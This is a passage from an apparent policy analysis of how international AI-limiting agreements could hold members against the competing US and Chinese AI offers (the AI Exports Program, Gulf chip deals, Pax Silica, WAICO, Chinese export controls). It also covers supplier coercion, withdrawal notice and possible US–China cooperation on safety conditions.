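A state can secretly prepare to withdraw before giving notice, or dispute how much notice it owes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that the withdrawal was now "automatic and immediate", according to KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003). An AI agreement could require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again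 if it later decides to leave. It could also require suppliers to give notice before ending deliveries, so that recipients have time to find alternatives.

### Dependence and coercion

If suppliers can withdraw benefits, they can also use them to coerce recipients. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that "sharing" may amount to dependency, and that benefit-sharing on American terms could strengthen American dominance without giving poorer countries much capacity of their own. Once a country has built its schools and tax offices around a foreign model, switching is expensive. The supplier could then demand things unrelated to AI safety, such as mining rights or votes at the UN.

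Governments do use such leverage. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and resumed when Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal. A country that relied on American AI for its defence could face similar pressure.

However, a country that stays out of an agreement may be even more dependent. It would probably buy chips and models from the same few foreign companies, without a notice period, a right of appeal or any say in the rules. For example, foreign buyers had no vote when the United States set chip caps in its Diffusion Framework, or when it withdrew them.

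This reply is persuasive for a small country with no prospect of building frontier AI. It is weaker for a middle power that would have to give up alternatives it already has, such as a promising programme or another supplier. It also depends on the agreement restraining suppliers. If a supplier can decide by itself that a recipient has broken the rules, membership gives the recipient little protection.

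An agreement could allow suppliers to cut off a state only for listed violations, and have an independent panel decide whether a violation had occurred. It could also leave recipients free to buy from other suppliers and to run open-weight models that met its limits. But a panel takes time, and members would want to act within days if a state seemed about to train a forbidden model. They could let suppliers immediately suspend computing power for large training runs, while hospitals and other essential services kept their access until the panel ruled.

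## When the United States and China make competing offers

A state that fears one supplier will cut it off can look for another. In 2026 the United States and China are both offering AI to other countries, and neither generally requires recipients to accept limits on frontier AI. These offers improve what every potential member can get without joining an international AI agreement, so the agreement has to offer more.

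### How a rival offer changes the bargain

In the first worked example, the country without frontier AI put the burdens of membership at 10. Suppose the United States leads the agreement and China stays out. China might offer the country AI access worth 5 without inspections, and might also buy some of the exports that members refuse to buy. The table shows how much the country would then gain by joining.

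| What the country can get from China as an outsider | Better AI access from joining | Avoided trade losses | Added safety | Total, against burdens of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| AI and a market for its exports | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the last case, members would have to add benefits worth a little over 6. They could instead drop the inspections, which would reduce the country's burdens and cost members no money. Rivalry between suppliers can therefore weaken safety conditions before it increases the benefits much.

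Something similar has happened in development lending. Diego Hernandez's *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), which covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, finds that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans when the borrower also received Chinese aid. States may resist inspectors more or less strongly than they resist budget reforms, but a competing offer gives them bargaining power in the same way.

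### Six arrangements compared

The table covers three American arrangements, two Chinese ones and a United Nations forum. China's proposed export controls would restrict supply, but they are included because they would determine what China can offer and to whom.

| Arrangement | What a state gets | What it gives in return | Are limits on frontier AI a condition? | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
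| American AI Exports Program | A package of chips, models and applications to buy | Payment, and a package free of Chinese companies | No | It keeps delivered hardware but may lose services and future licences |
| Gulf chip deals | Licences for large numbers of advanced chips | Investment in the United States and protection against smuggling | No | The United States can refuse further licences |
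| Pax Silica | Joint projects and investment in supply chains | A promise to reduce risky dependence | No | No formal penalty |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training, joint research and help finding suppliers | An annual contribution | No | A year's notice, and any unpaid contributions remain due |
| China's proposed export controls | Licensed access to listed Chinese technology | Compliance with the licence | Preventing misuse is one aim, but no such limits have appeared | China could refuse further licences |
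| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A voice in discussions | Nothing | No | It loses only its voice |

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the program's creation on 23 July 2025. Its aims, according to the background notice in the Federal Register (2025), are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

Groups of companies apply to sell complete packages, which must include hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for uses such as health care or farming, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The companies do not need a buyer when they apply. If officials select a package, American diplomats and trade staff can promote it abroad. Its makers may also get priority when they seek export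 licences or federal financing, but selection guarantees neither.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that the companies submitted 78 applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected 33 groups with 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November.

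Most of the conditions concern who supplies the technology. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, and packages may not contain open-weight models from such countries. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models for its own country. This exception could appeal to governments that want technological self-determination.

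Officials also consider cybersecurity and the risk that chips will reach the wrong users. But the call for proposals does not require a buyer's government to regulate frontier AI, admit inspectors or limit training runs. An individual US export licence could impose such conditions on a buyer, but they would not bind the United States.

The AI Exports Program is a weak incentive wherever customers could have bought the same products without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue without it. The program's call for proposals does, however, favour markets where American involvement could determine whether a buyer chooses American technology or a rival's. A demand for safety limits would also be most likely to send buyers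 to China in these markets.

### Chips for the Gulf

The largest American offers have gone to rich states. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to align its security rules with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted to others.

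In November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. A year later the department announced a partnership that would let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

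These requirements address theft and smuggling but do not cover what the buyers train. If one GB300 does the work of two and a half H100s, 35,000 GB300s would need a little over three hours, under favourable conditions, to complete the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. Negotiators of an agreement with that limit would have to ask Gulf states to accept inspections of hardware they already owned.

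The terms of an offer also depend on wider relations between the governments. In July 2026 the United States relaxed chip restrictions on the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline that appeared with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Using chips to reward other kinds of support makes them less useful as an incentive for safety, because a government may expect to get them without making safety commitments.

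Other buyers face tighter rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, and to require licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). So the United States can still withhold chips, as an agreement would require.

### Pax Silica

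Pax Silica is a group of states that the United States brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Australia and Singapore were among the first to join. Qatar and the UAE signed its declaration in January 2026, and India followed in February.

Members get a way to coordinate investment and find partners for joint projects. In return, they make non-binding promises to reduce dependence that others could exploit and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. A member could leave without breaking a treaty, but it might miss out on future projects.

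Pax Silica matters to an AI agreement because it includes states that make memory chips and essential manufacturing equipment. If these states refused to supply countries outside the agreement, joining it would be worth more. But Pax Silica currently directs cooperation towards America's partners, whether or not they limit AI. A state that already receives its benefits has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for similar ones.

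### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

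Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is to match members that need AI with others that can supply it, build skills, encourage research and open-source development, and coordinate technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. Its purposes include addressing AI's risks, but its stated membership terms don't oblige a state to restrain its developers. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership.

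Members must pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. They must also give at least a year's notice before leaving, three times what Finke suggests for an agreement that limits AI, but a long notice period is easy to accept when members have so few obligations.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, according to Cao and Sun and to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founders ratified and only 26 attended, 18 could carry a decision. So although China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters, it has no formal veto, unlike the United States in the early years of Intelsat.

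Alongside the agreement, China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and will let 30 countries use its MAZU weather-warning system, according to Beijing Review's *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026). Spread evenly, the training comes to about seven places a year for each of the G77's 134 members. China described these offers as help for developing countries, not as rewards for joining WAICO, so countries may not have to join to receive them.

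The more important return for China may be influence. Most WAICO members have limited technical capacity, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves open whether they will shape the organization's standards or adopt Chinese ones. The United States has a similar aim. Its trade under secretary, William Kimmitt, wants the world's AI infrastructure to use American "technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration.

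### China's proposed export controls

China has also begun preparing ways to withhold AI. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but could let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API without permission. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

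China's Ministry of Commerce expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

If China applied the controls strictly, a state outside an agreement would find it harder to get the newest Chinese models in a form it could keep. It could still use models it had already downloaded, but its alternative to joining would be weaker. China would also be better placed to offer a benefit that it could withhold from non-members, since hosted access is easier to withdraw than a downloaded model. But China could equally use the controls to support its own bloc, by granting generous licences to friendly states and refusing them to others.

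### A forum for everyone

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, so a government can take part without choosing between the United States and China. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and an international scientific panel in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Governments can use it to compare policies and hear scientific advice, but it does not provide chips, models or market access. The proposed UN capacity fund would be separate and still needs donors.

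Magliveras notes that these UN initiatives cannot create binding law and that nobody there is discussing an AI treaty. The United States has also resisted a larger UN role. In February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the scientific panel's 40 members, while 117 countries voted in favour. The Dialogue could still help an AI agreement by giving user states a place to coordinate their demands before the United States and China settle the terms without them.

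### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries mostly ask for access, skills and a say in the rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity that more than 140 countries had sponsored. It called for help with technology and skills, and for a non-discriminatory business environment. In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at India's AI summit that promoted wider access through voluntary cooperation.

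Some are wary of early regulation. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued in Shanghai that countries must be able to adopt AI and join the AI economy before it is regulated (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Enkhbayar no longer speaks for a government, but the G77 has expressed a similar priority in objecting to conditions on nuclear assistance.

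Other governments want protection as well as access. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy includes reducing risks among its main aims, alongside building skills and attracting investment. These risks include bias, lost jobs and threats to African cultures. An agreement that dealt only with superintelligence would leave out much of what these governments mean by safety, so help with more immediate harms could also encourage them to join.

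Many governments would also rather deal with both powers than choose one. Malaysia has joined WAICO and hosts large data centres that run on American chips. Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement in July and the American-led Artemis Accords in October. The US exports program bars Chinese companies from its packages, but not buyers whose governments belong to WAICO. A state can therefore use each offer to improve its terms with the other power, and would lose some of that leverage if the two powers agreed on common conditions.

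### If the two powers agree

American and Chinese leaders held two rounds of talks on AI in the autumn of 2026. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after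 the talks included that point.

An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and regular meetings could help prepare for inspections. But neither government has announced a limit on training or a common condition for supplying other countries, so their competing offers remain in place.

Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by both powers could attract nearly all other states, including reluctant ones, because of the two countries' political influence and lead in AI. If both refused to supply outsiders, the country in the example would have no rival offer, and the value of joining would return to 12. Any other developer would also face pressure from both powers. The argument is persuasive for states that depend on foreign chips and markets, though they could still use models they had downloaded or smuggle in hardware. It is less persuasive for nuclear-armed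 states, which can resist much heavier pressure.

People who fear a cartel worry about this same power. With benefits of 12 and burdens of 10, the country gains 2 by joining. If the United States and China set terms together, they could cut its AI access from 6 to just over 4 and it would still join, whereas competing suppliers might have let it keep the difference. They could also write limits that preserved their own lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did as the main drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

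Scher and colleagues would allow other influential states onto the governing council, but prefer to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. A state asked to join could reasonably demand a guaranteed minimum of AI access and a vote on how members share benefits, even if the United States and China kept their vetoes over safety limits.

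Competition may also spread benefits faster than a treaty could. The United States created its exports program partly to displace Chinese technology, and cheap Chinese open-weight models give American companies a reason to lower their prices. Neither country had to wait for the other's consent before selling chips or training officials. But competition favours customers with money or strategic value. Qatar can import tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, while China's promise to the whole developing world includes 1,000 training places a year.

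The two powers could also agree on safety conditions and keep competing over everything else. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in 1992 to require safeguards from buyers, but they still competed for reactor sales. An AI version might require every buyer of a large cluster to accept inspections, whichever country sold the chips. Buyers would keep their choice of supplier, and no supplier could win a customer by dropping the inspections.

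Such a rule would last only if neither the United States nor China made exceptions for its partners. In 2008, the United States obtained an exception for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. China, which had joined the group in 2004, later built more reactors in Pakistan and argued that an earlier agreement covered them.
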